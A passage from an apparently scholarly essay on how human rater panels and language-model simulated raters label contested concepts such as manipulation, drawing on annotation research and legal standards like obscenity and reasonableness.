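If a label changes with a new sample, a researcher might reasonably hire more raters, which helps when the change was due to chance. Suppose the shop recruits raters at random from a website where 60% of people are under 30. If 80% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones would call the guilt messages manipulative, then 60% of everyone on the website would. A sample of 100 will usually come within about ten percentage points of that figure, and a sample of 10,000 within about one.

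Such sampling error can be large in ordinary labelling projects. Guerdan and colleagues generated artificial data in which decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population's answers for 30% of the items. Increasing the ratings per item from one to three helped them choose a good judge more than anything else they varied. One rating per item on a fully specified question worked as well as three on a question that was not fully specified.

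But if only 30% of the shop's customers are under 30, the true figure for customers is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.3$, or 45%. The website gives 60% however many of its users answer, so asking ten thousand of them would only make the researcher more confident of the wrong number.

If she knows each rater's age, she can correct this by giving older raters more weight, so that their share matches the share of older people among the customers. This works only if raters and customers of the same age answer alike. If the website's older users are unusually fond of online shopping, for example, weighting by age won't make the raters' answers match the customers'.

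She must also choose a reference population before she can make the correction. Perhaps it should include only the customers who received the guilt messages. If 70% of those are under 30, the figure is 65%, so the messages are manipulative according to the people who got them but not according to customers as a whole. Both figures could be free of sampling error. The general public would give a third figure, and the shop's critics might want to ask only people who find it hard to say no.

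Statistical methods can't determine which of these populations to ask. Basile and colleagues say that collecting many labels can produce a sample that represents "the population of interest", which is true but leaves open whose interest should determine that population. Guerdan and colleagues give examples such as all of a system's users in a region, women over 45, and licensed radiologists. There are good reasons to ask radiologists about an X-ray. For manipulation, the choice may depend on what a developer thinks is wrong with it. A developer who objects that it makes people feel trapped might give most weight to the customers who tried to leave, while one who objects to deception might prefer people who know what was true.

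*Jury Learning*, a 2022 system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that Xu and Jurgens discuss, predicts how individual raters would vote and lets the developer choose the makeup of the jury. The developer in effect sets the weights $w_g$ by hand, which is more transparent than letting them depend on who is available on a website. Using predicted votes raises the separate question of whether models can estimate what groups think.

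### How much groups differ

Xu and Jurgens collect mixed evidence on whether different groups give different answers, and the results depend heavily on the task. Researchers have found differences by gender in hate speech labels, and links between people's political or racial attitudes and what they call toxic, including how they judge African American English. People from a community where gangs were active labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But when people judge how similar words are, or whether one sentence follows from another, their demographics don't consistently explain their answers, and adding demographics to models has sometimes improved predictions very little.

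*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns a task in which raters decide how two pieces of text are related when no word such as "because" marks the relation. If someone writes "He went home. It was raining", the rain may be the reason he left or just part of the scene. People often disagree about such cases, but here too researchers haven't linked the disagreement to the raters' age or background.

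For the 2023 dataset DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Lora Aroyo and colleagues had many people judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations and recorded each person's background, so researchers can compare how different groups rated each conversation. These comparisons need many raters. With 25 people in each of two groups, the shares calling a conversation unsafe have to differ by roughly 27 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Dividing people by both age and gender makes each group smaller, so the difference has to be even larger.

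Xu and Jurgens also report that variables such as age and gender explain only a small fraction of the variation in answers. This might suggest that the mix of raters hardly matters, but it doesn't follow. Suppose that two equally large groups call a message manipulative 60% and 40% of the time. Statisticians measure how much group membership explains by dividing the variance between groups by the total variance:

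$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.5\times0.5}=0.04$$

Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in labels, because raters within each group disagree so much. It is a poor predictor of any one rater's label, but it can still decide the majority when the vote is close. A panel drawn only from the first group would usually call the message manipulative, while a panel drawn only from the second usually wouldn't.

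A large gap between groups can also leave the majority label unchanged. If 95% of one group and 65% of another say yes, the gap is 30 points, but most raters say yes whatever the mix of the two groups. The mix can change the majority label only if one group's rate is above 50% and the other's is below. Studies of group differences would be more useful here if they reported how often that happens.

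Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues that individual annotators also gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If we apply this figure to a yes-or-no question and assume that everyone is equally unreliable, each rater departs from their usual answer about 15% of the time. A population whose usual answer was always "yes" would then split about 85 to 15. Inconsistency of that size can't turn full agreement into a 60 to 40 split, though people may well be less consistent on difficult items.

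People's values may predict their judgements better than their background does. Another study in the survey found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more strongly than people's culture or where they lived. That fits the invented groups, who differ in their criterion for manipulation but might be identical in age, gender and nationality. Researchers who want to know whether raters hold rival conceptions should probably ask them what makes something manipulative, since balancing the sample by age won't reveal it.

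### Labels that survive every mix

A defender of aggregation can reply that the problem affects only some labels. Everybody says that flattery combined with guilt is manipulative, so item 4 counts as manipulative however the raters are weighted. If other labels also stay the same across every mix of people a developer could plausibly have asked, it seems unfair to call them artifacts of the sample.

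This is right, and developers could use it. They could report how many outputs count as manipulative under every plausible mix of raters, how many under none, and how many under only some, instead of giving one figure for how often a model manipulates people. For the shopping assistant, those numbers are one, zero and three. Someone comparing two models would then know whether the ranking depended on who did the rating.

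But stability depends on which groups the researcher compares. Suppose each age group contains equal numbers of people from Groups A, B and C. Two thirds of every age group will call the guilt messages manipulative, so the majority label stays the same whatever the mix of ages. Changing the mix of criteria can still change the label, because a majority from Group B would reverse it. A researcher who recorded only ages would therefore report a stable label for an item on which people hold rival conceptions.

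Dividing raters into smaller groups makes fewer labels stable. If every rater counts as her own group and any mix of groups is allowed, a single dissenter makes a label unstable, even if she clicked the wrong button. The developer therefore has to say which groupings and mixes are plausible. The developer can easily defend ruling out, for example, a panel made up entirely of the shop's own marketing staff. Excluding people who think that true messages can't manipulate is harder to defend, because it takes a side in the dispute.

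A label can also be stable because everybody shares a mistake. In the imagined poll of 1800 about marital rape, most people in every group the pollster thought to compare might have given the same answer. Changing the groups' weights would then not have changed the result.

Even when everyone is right, agreement on one case doesn't provide a rule for the next. The three groups say yes to item 4 for three different reasons. A developer who trained a model only on cases like this would have perfectly stable labels, and the model could fit them all by learning any one of the three criteria. If the assistant dropped the flattery and sent only the guilt messages, those labels would no longer determine the model's answer, and the groups would disagree again.

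## What simulated raters can and cannot stand in for

To find out whether a label would change with a different mix of raters, a developer needs many raters from every group, and recruiting them is slow and expensive. Language models can generate judgements in seconds, so researchers increasingly use them to predict how people would judge an item instead of asking people directly.

A model could replace the shop's customers in three different tasks. It could estimate what share of them would call the guilt messages manipulative. It could produce answers that vary as much as the customers' own, with the same kinds of people on each side. Or it could reproduce their reasons, including which arguments would change their minds. A model that correctly estimates 60% may still be poor at the other two tasks, since that number contains no information about who disagrees or why.

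### Ways of simulating a rater

The most familiar way to simulate a rater is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular person. *More Is Not More* (2026) compares prompts that describe the person in more or less detail. One gives only a role, such as an elementary school teacher. A fuller one names the teacher as Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who teaches in Atlanta, and a longer one adds her education, household income, marital status, religion and politics. A researcher can write hundreds of these descriptions to match census proportions, ask the model the same question with each one, and count the answers.

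Amin and colleagues asked the model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than simulating its individual members. They cite research by Nicole Meister and colleagues in which models described a distribution of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play.

A researcher can also fine-tune a model on real ratings to predict the judgements of particular raters or the split between them. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Part of the training reward depends on how close the confidence is to the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and the model answers "offensive" with confidence 0.9, the gap is 0.3 and this part of the reward is 0.7 out of 1. Lu and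 colleagues report that the method makes models less overconfident about comments that divide people. But "confidence" has an unusual meaning here, since 0.6 means that about 60% of people would agree with the label. Annotators who hold rival conceptions may each be quite certain of their answer.

### Estimating a group's average

Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for simulated raters. They treat the model as one more estimator of the share of a group that would say yes, and work out the mean squared error (MSE) of the average of $k$ estimates:

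$$\text{MSE}=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

The bias $\mu$ is the difference between the average estimate and the true share. The variance $V$ measures how much single estimates scatter around their average, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates once the bias is removed. The variance of an average of $k$ estimates is $V/k$ plus $\gamma V(k-1)/k$, which rearranges into the last two terms of the formula. The last term, the reducible variance, shrinks as $k$ grows. The squared bias and the term $\gamma V$, called the correlation floor, remain however many estimates a researcher collects.

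The opinion of one randomly chosen group member is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the share of the group that would say yes. If that share is 60%, her answer counts as either 0% or 100%, so it misses by 60 or 40 points. A model that always estimates 75% is wrong by 15 points every time, yet it takes the average of at least eleven randomly chosen people's answers to achieve a lower expected squared error.

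To test real models, Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments. They planned to ask at least 50 raters from each target group whether they themselves found a comment toxic, and they treated the share who said yes as the truth. On average, about 55 women and 54 men rated each comment, which met the goal. The researchers recruited non-binary raters separately and averaged only 15 per comment, so that benchmark is rough. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 15 typically misses it by about 13 points.

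For women's judgements, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. That average is itself imprecise. On a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of four women's ratings typically misses by 24 points, though the error is smaller where nearly everyone agrees. But many labelling projects use only three to five raters, and one cheap query to a model might do as well. The models also did better than people who were asked to estimate a group's answers. Those people tended to underestimate how many members of the group would object, and women were especially inaccurate about men.

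A model might achieve this just by predicting which comments most people dislike. To check, Amin and colleagues compared the difference a model predicted between two groups' ratings of each comment with the real difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's answers, neither of which is high. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the human estimates and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models. Models seem to predict fairly well how offensive a comment is in general, but much less well whom it would offend.

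Accuracy also sometimes fell as the group became narrower. On the DICES chatbot conversations, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and still larger errors for college-educated Black or Latina women. But many models showed no such decline between Generation Z as a whole and its less educated men, so narrower groups aren't always harder to predict. Amin and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to judgements that are more contested than toxicity, such as moral ones. Judgements about manipulation may well be among these.

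### Criterion drift

Reasoning at length before answering sometimes made the models' estimates much worse, though it often helps models with difficult problems. Amin and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on the non-binary task to find out why. The models tended to switch from estimating how many people would call the comment toxic to deciding whether it was toxic under the definitions in the prompt, a change the researchers call criterion drift.

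In one example, a comment declared that men are trash. The model Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that they aren't men and so weren't its target. The actual figure was 89%, apparently because they were reacting to the comment's hostility rather than working out whom it insulted.

The drift generally lowered the estimates. This helped a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, whose average estimate without reasoning was 79%, compared with a true average of 63%. It hurt Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, whose averages were already slightly too low at 61% and 59%. So a model's estimates can become more accurate on average without the model understanding the group any better.

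### A hundred answers from one model

Averaging a hundred estimates from one model does not give the accuracy of a few hundred people, even if a single estimate is as accurate as the average of a few people's judgements. In the error formula, averaging reduces variance but not bias. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt hardly vary and all have the same bias, so averaging them removes little error.

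Amin and colleagues compared some models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. For a version of Google's Gemma 3, post-training reduced the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 and raised the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. If the bias were the same for every comment and repeated answers had independent errors, the formula would give these typical errors:

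| | One answer | Average of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 18 points | 2 points |
| After post-training | 10 points | 10 points |

The real errors would be larger, because biases on different comments partly cancel out when averaged, but the pattern should still hold. Post-training made a single answer more useful, but the next ninety-nine add almost nothing because they only measure the same model's judgement more precisely.

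We can also think of the model as one draw from the many models a researcher might have used. The shared error then appears as correlation rather than bias, and $k$ answers are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred answers are worth about two. With 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

Raising a model's temperature setting, which makes its output more random, barely improved accuracy in Amin and colleagues' tests. Combining models from different developers helped a little, but the combination was often less accurate than the best single model. Giving one model many personas doesn't solve the problem either. In preliminary work for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between simulated annotators depended more on the underlying model than on the persona, so they used models from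 several developers instead.

### Which items divide people, and by how much

A researcher who wants to measure the spread of opinion needs to know which items divide people and how large the division is. Models are considerably better at identifying the items that divide people than at estimating the size of the division. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reran text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, on subjects such as negative campaigning, climate security and emotive rhetoric. The three, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions.

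On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with them between 0.29 and 0.44. The models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, which the title calls observational equivalence. A further 165 crowd workers agreed with the students less than the recent models did.

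The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the 13 models that said yes. On the higher-agreement tasks, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for the rest. For comparison, a text on which two of the 13 models dissent scores 0.26.

This is good evidence that disagreement among models can identify difficult texts. It is much weaker evidence that models would reproduce the size of the disagreement, because three coders can only be unanimous or split two to one. Three labels can't show whether a text divides the population 80 to 20 or 60 to 40, since three randomly chosen people would often split in either case (48% of the time in the first and 72% in the second).

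Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. When they wrote clearer rules for one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. Their explanation fits this task well, but a similar rise in agreement about manipulation wouldn't show that raters had merely been confused. Raters from Group B could follow a rule that counts pressure as manipulative, and agree perfectly with Group C, while thinking the rule was wrong.

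Research on emotions directly compares the distributions of people's and models' answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 categories and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models. They measured the gap between people and models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on ratings from the same collection, scored 0.30.

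With only three to five people rating each comment, the human distributions are crude, so even an excellent model would have scored above 0. But the fine-tuned model was scored against the same distributions and still did better. Its uncertainty also matched the raters' disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the other four models. Those four were fairly small, and the strongest current models may do better.

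Higher temperatures brought the models' distributions somewhat closer to the human ones, but Inoshita and colleagues caution that random sampling differs from human disagreement. People disagree about a sarcastic comment because they have different backgrounds and read it differently, whereas a model's answers vary at a high temperature because it picks less probable words more often. A developer could raise the temperature until 40% of the answers about the guilt messages were "no", but those answers would not simulate a member of Group B, who has a reason for saying no and would say it again about the next true message.

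### The same order, a different boundary

Even a model that ranks items almost exactly as people do may draw the line somewhere else. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate the two with Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. They used a collection of social media comments in which people had answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model for a rater's choice between two neighbouring answers is

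$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, and higher answers are more hateful. The hatefulness of the comment is $\theta$, and $\delta$ is how much it takes to answer yes to the question. The rater's own threshold is $\alpha$, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. If one rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers, another whose $\alpha$ is one unit lower will choose the more hateful of them 73% of the time.

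Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate the comments. The scale they built from the models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the one they built from people's, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But all nine models had a lower threshold than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which applies similar methods to essay marking, notes that examiners have long had this problem, because two can track quality equally well while one is consistently harsher. The threshold matters at least as much as the order for a concept's extension. If people and a model rank ten comments identically, but people call the top four hateful and the model the top six, they disagree about two comments despite a perfect correlation.

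It also means that a panel of these nine models would not represent the half of the population that flags less readily than the median. Choosing different models could change that somewhat, since the more capable models in a wider set of 33 tended to flag less.

Correcting for a single threshold would not remove all of the difference between the models and people. The nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" especially readily, but were generally less ready to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. After reading examples, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did and used the general label more broadly. All nine also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general thresholds would predict.

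### How little a persona adds

Personas are supposed to supply the missing variety. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 640 Korean personas on eight policy questions from national surveys, using GPT-6-sol as the main model and repeating the test with five others. It compared the share of personas who chose a given answer with the share of real people who did.

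| What the model knew about the person | Average gap from the survey |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 points |
| A Korean citizen | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| The same, with a full life story | 31 points |

Demographic details helped, but the life story added nothing. A gap of 30 points is enough to turn a clear majority into a minority. The personas were also no better than guessing at showing which of two groups favoured an answer more. They matched the direction of the survey difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51, and tied in the other 10.

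The personas were also far too alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics. The questions were about policy rather than whether a concept applied, so the figures may differ for judgements about manipulation. But the pattern is consistent with research that Amin and colleagues cite, in which Matthias Orlikowski and others fine-tuned models to imitate individual annotators and found that demographic information wasn't enough to predict their ratings.

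### Arguments and changes of mind

For a contested concept, whether the shop's customers would still disagree after a proper discussion matters more than their first answers. Simulating the discussion would be much cheaper than holding it, but the simulation could stand in for the real discussion only if the simulated customers changed their minds when the real ones would.

Jang and colleagues had their simulated Koreans discuss the survey questions in groups of six, with three agents on each side. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and the exchanges looked like real deliberation, with respectful replies and reasons for both positions. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the control groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as the discussion groups, which means that much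 of the change didn't depend on hearing other agents. Adding a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position sharply reduced the change.

Gallie's wavering supporter was justified in switching teams because something about the other team's play gave him a reason to. If an agent would have switched after talking only to itself, its switch is no evidence that the opposing arguments were any good. The other agents did have some influence, mostly on the one question that had already divided the personas, so a more contested subject might produce more real exchange.

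Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. Even with these real profiles, the agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

Simulated groups may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. After adjusting for differences in how people and agents took part, Shao found that the agents reached full consensus about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Reaching consensus did not indicate that the agents had found the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly found that panels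 of three AI judges were least accurate when they had to deliberate until they agreed, and more accurate when they voted separately.

For a logic puzzle, a false consensus is easy to detect because we know the answer. If simulated customers discussed the guilt messages and all agreed that they were manipulative, we couldn't tell from the transcript whether real customers would do the same. A developer might then mistake the models' convergence for evidence that the dispute was only a misunderstanding.

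### Would a perfect simulation be enough?

Two gaps separate a simulated answer from the extension of a concept. The first is between the simulation and what people really think, and this section has so far discussed only the size of that gap. Better models, fine-tuning and checks against real raters should all help to shrink it, and researchers can measure their progress by asking real people. The second is between what people think and what falls under the concept.

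Suppose that a future model predicts every customer's answer, reasons and changes of mind without error. The shop could then poll all its customers at almost no cost, but it would learn nothing that a real poll wouldn't have shown. The customer from Group B could accept the poll as accurate and still deny that the guilt messages were manipulative, and a perfect simulation would include her argument that the majority was wrong.

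Opinion may determine what some concepts apply to. If "manipulative" just meant whatever most of the shop's customers would call manipulative, a perfect simulation of those customers would settle every case. But it would do so only because of that theory of meaning, and a good enough survey would work just as well. Anyone who rejected the theory would be no more persuaded by the simulation than by the survey.

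A better objection is that a model could simulate people no survey can reach, such as customers who know every relevant fact and have thought about the question for a year. If a concept applies to whatever such idealised judges would say it applies to, simulation might provide evidence that nothing else could. But the choice of judges can still favour one conception, and the judges may still disagree. Researchers also couldn't check the simulation's accuracy, because there are no idealised customers to compare it with. If the simulated judges all agreed, the cause might be reflection, or it might just be a tendency to agree, like that of the agents in Shao's experiment.

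Training a model to predict opinion more accurately may make it less accurate about the concept, and vice versa. If a model in 1800 had been asked what share of adults would say that a man who forced sex on his wife had raped her, an accurate estimate would have been very low. A model with criterion drift might instead have applied Blackstone's definition of rape, sex by force and against the woman's will, and given a much higher figure. That figure would have been badly wrong as an estimate of opinion, but reformers would have said it was a better judgement about rape than the poll. The drifting model deserves little credit for this, since it would have applied a bad definition just as faithfully.

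### What simulation adds

Simulated raters can still help researchers tell differences between items from differences between raters. With a human panel, researchers rarely know whether two items got different labels because the items differed or because different people saw them. *LLM Judges as Raters* could separate the two because it had every AI judge mark every essay, repeatedly, for more than 100,000 scores in all.

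Simulation also makes it easier to vary the mix of raters. A developer can estimate each group's rate once and then calculate the label for any population, instead of recruiting a new panel each time. This works only if the model gets the differences between groups roughly right, which is where models are weakest. In the earlier example, 80% of younger customers and 30% of older ones would call the guilt messages manipulative. Suppose a model instead estimates 55% and 60%. Raising the younger group's share from 30% to 60% would increase the true overall figure from 45% to 60%, but the simulated figure would fall from 58.5% to 57%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the mix made little difference. A modest number of real ratings from each group would reveal the mistake.

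Disagreement between models shows where human effort would help most, even when the models aren't accurate copies of people. In a study by He and colleagues, six models applied an early set of labelling instructions to thousands of remarks from transcripts of tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their decisions, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the instructions. Models following the new version matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had spent six months refining by hand.

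Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to report a range as well. If 300 of 1,000 messages are clearly manipulative and another 200 could defensibly be classified either way, the reported range is 30% to 50%. The researcher has people judge a random sample for ambiguity and uses their judgements to correct the models' estimate of how many messages are ambiguous.

For contested concepts, the most promising approach may be to give simulated raters a criterion instead of an age and a home town. The shop could have a model apply the criteria of Groups A, B and C separately to every message its assistant sends. Models' tendency to apply a rubric distorts their estimates of opinion, but this task requires it. The shop would still need to check samples against people who hold each view. It would then know which messages count as manipulative under all three conceptions,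 which under none, and which under only some.

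## Fixing a boundary by decision

Even if the shop learns that its guilt messages are manipulative under two conceptions but not the third, it still has to decide whether its assistant should send them. It can decide by setting its own rule, without discovering where the boundary of manipulation lies, and its customers can go on disagreeing about the concept. A vote among raters might be a useful way to choose that rule, even if it is poor evidence about what counts as manipulation.

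### Stipulating a meaning

A stipulation is a decision to use a word in a certain way for a particular purpose. Suppose the shop's policy for approving messages defines "manipulative" to cover any appeal to guilt made after a customer has tried to leave. The customer from Group B can't refute this by pointing out that the messages are true, because the shop has only announced how it will use the word. She can still complain that the rule is unclear, unfair or badly suited to its purpose. If the shop instead told a journalist that such messages are manipulative, it would be making a claim about manipulation, which she could say is false.

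Courts also stipulate what words mean. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court majority noted that dictionaries define "obscene" as disgusting or repulsive, but that in law the word had a "specific judicial meaning" limited to material about sex. Someone who calls a massacre obscene is using the word in its ordinary sense, and the legal definition doesn't show that she is wrong.

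A stipulation can also leave the details to other people. The shop's policy might count a message as manipulative whenever most of a panel of customers say it is. Under that policy, the majority can't be wrong about which messages to block, because its vote decides the matter, just as a coin toss decides which team kicks off.

### Community standards

American obscenity law deliberately uses collective judgement to fix a boundary. The defendant in *Miller* had advertised illustrated sex books in a mass mailing. The judge told the jury to apply the community standards of California, and it convicted him.

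Since 1957 no majority of the justices had agreed on a test for obscenity. For some years they had decided cases by counting votes, 31 of them in all, reversing a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the Constitution protected the material. The majority in *Miller* complained that this had made the Court an unreviewable board of censors, and that nobody had justified the practice except by necessity. The votes settled each case but gave booksellers no rule for the next book. Similarly, a majority of Groups A, B and C can label four messages without agreeing on what makes a message manipulative.

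By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a new test with three parts. Material is obscene only if:

1. the average person, judging by the community's current standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex;
2. it shows sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way;
3. as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

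Juries may answer the first two questions by the standards of the community where the trial takes place rather than a national standard. Two juries in different states could therefore disagree about whether the same brochure is patently offensive without either making a mistake.

The third question, whether a work has value, does not depend on local standards. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), two bookshop attendants appealed because the trial judges had told the juries to apply Illinois standards to this question too. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was unconstitutional. It held that a work's value does not change with local approval, and that a reasonable person might find value in a book that most people dismiss. Justice Scalia joined this part of the opinion but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people have found art in a copy of a soup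 can.

Treating the questions differently makes sense. The value requirement exists to protect unpopular work, and it would do little to protect such work if the majority decided what had value. A rule against manipulation may similarly be meant to protect customers who find it unusually hard to say no. If so, a majority of ordinary customers may be the wrong people to decide which messages it covers.

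### The reasonable person

Courts also draw on community judgement when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. If someone slips on a spill in a supermarket, a jury may have to decide whether the staff had a reasonable time to clean it up beforehand. Legal theorists call this test a standard, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, because applying it takes judgement. They disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do.

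Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested a third possibility, that ordinary people combine the average and the ideal when they judge what is reasonable. In the largest of his three experiments, 217 people answered questions about 13 quantities that matter in law, such as the delay before a criminal trial. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable and legally reasonable amounts. For the trial delay, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, when chance would put it there for about a third of them. Two smaller experiments on everyday quantities, such as lies told per week, found the same pattern for 17 of 20 items in one and 18 of 20 in the other.

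Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the usual and the ideal. The pattern in the means is clear, but a mix of people with rival conceptions could also produce it. Suppose 30% of people think "reasonable" means average and answer 17 weeks, while 70% think it means ideal and answer 7. Their mean is 10 weeks, although nobody gave that answer or holds a hybrid view. To rule this out, one would need to check the spread of individual answers or ask the same people all the questions.

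Other experiments support part of this picture. In four studies by Jaeger (2021), people's judgements depended on how others behave, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost, the criterion many economists of law prefer. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, draws a similar conclusion from the research since his first paper. Less reassuringly for the law, three studies in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* suggest that people's judgements also depend on the outcome. A jury might then call a cleaning routine unreasonable only because somebody slipped.

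Tobia also argues that courts should apply the hybrid standard. He can't establish this from his surveys alone, so he relies partly on legal theories that tie legal words to their ordinary meaning or use. The legal theorist Peter Westen, whom he quotes, objects that average people sometimes behave badly and that the law should hold them to account when they do. But a legal system can decide to let ordinary usage govern a term, and that decision makes a survey relevant.

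### Simulated jurors

If the law wants the community's view of what is reasonable, a language model might supply it more cheaply than a survey. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions, including Tobia's 13, to 26 models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared the answers with those of about 250 people (another 250 gave ideal amounts). The two distributions differed significantly on 23 of the questions. These are some of the largest differences in the median answers.

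| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement and that their typical answers were not wildly different on any question. That is fair for many questions, but hard to accept for detention, where the models' median was nine times the human one. They also found that the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies, though they had not designed the questions to test for this. The models' answers varied less than people's on most questions. Nearly all the models' answers about how much notice a landlord should give before entering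 a flat were 24 hours, as if they were applying a rule. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more hopeful. In three replications of earlier experiments, with over 10,000 simulated judgements, leading models gave more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits, as people had in the original experiments. He proposes that judges use such models to check their own intuitions, so that a judge who departs from lay opinion has to justify doing so. This would be useful if the models were accurate. But a judge who thought ten days a reasonable limit on detention would agree with the median person in Patel's survey, and the models would wrongly place her far from lay opinion. Arbel himself warns that models can exaggerate some effects and shrink others.

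### What gives a verdict authority

A jury's verdict binds people who think it is wrong. When an Oregon jury acquitted John Rideout in 1978, it settled whether the state could punish him for rape. A critic could accept that and still believe he had raped his wife. People have reasons to respect such verdicts even when they doubt the jury was right. The jury speaks for a named community, the law authorises it to decide, the legal test is public, and the defendant can appeal. Jurors rarely explain their verdicts, but judges give reasons for the test and for decisions on appeal. In *Miller v. California*, the majority relied on judges, rules of evidence and the presumption of innocence to restrain juries, and on independent review by higher courts to protect free speech.

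| | Jury | Panel of raters | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named community | The place where the trial is held | Sometimes | Often in the prompt, but none of its members take part |
| Authority to decide | The law | Whoever hired the raters | Whoever runs the model |
| Reasons | A public test and appeal judgments | Only if raters must explain their answers | Easy to generate, but they may not explain the model's answer |
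| Appeal | To a higher court | Usually only an internal review | Only if the developer offers one |

The shop could give a panel of raters more of these features. It could say that the panel represents the customers who received the guilt messages, recruit the raters from those customers, publish the raters' reasons, and let any customer challenge a decision. A simulated panel can't represent those customers in the same way because, even if it predicted their votes perfectly, none of them would have taken part or agreed to let it represent them.

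How much authority a panel needs depends on who has to obey it. The shop may decide what its own assistant sends, and it may use five raters or a model to help. It can't use the same panel to decide whether it has complied with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because regulators and courts decide that. Internal reviews are also not much like appeals. The senior reviewer in *IndicSafe* and the fifth person in *DisaBench* settled disagreements between raters, but a user who thought a label was wrong could not appeal to them.

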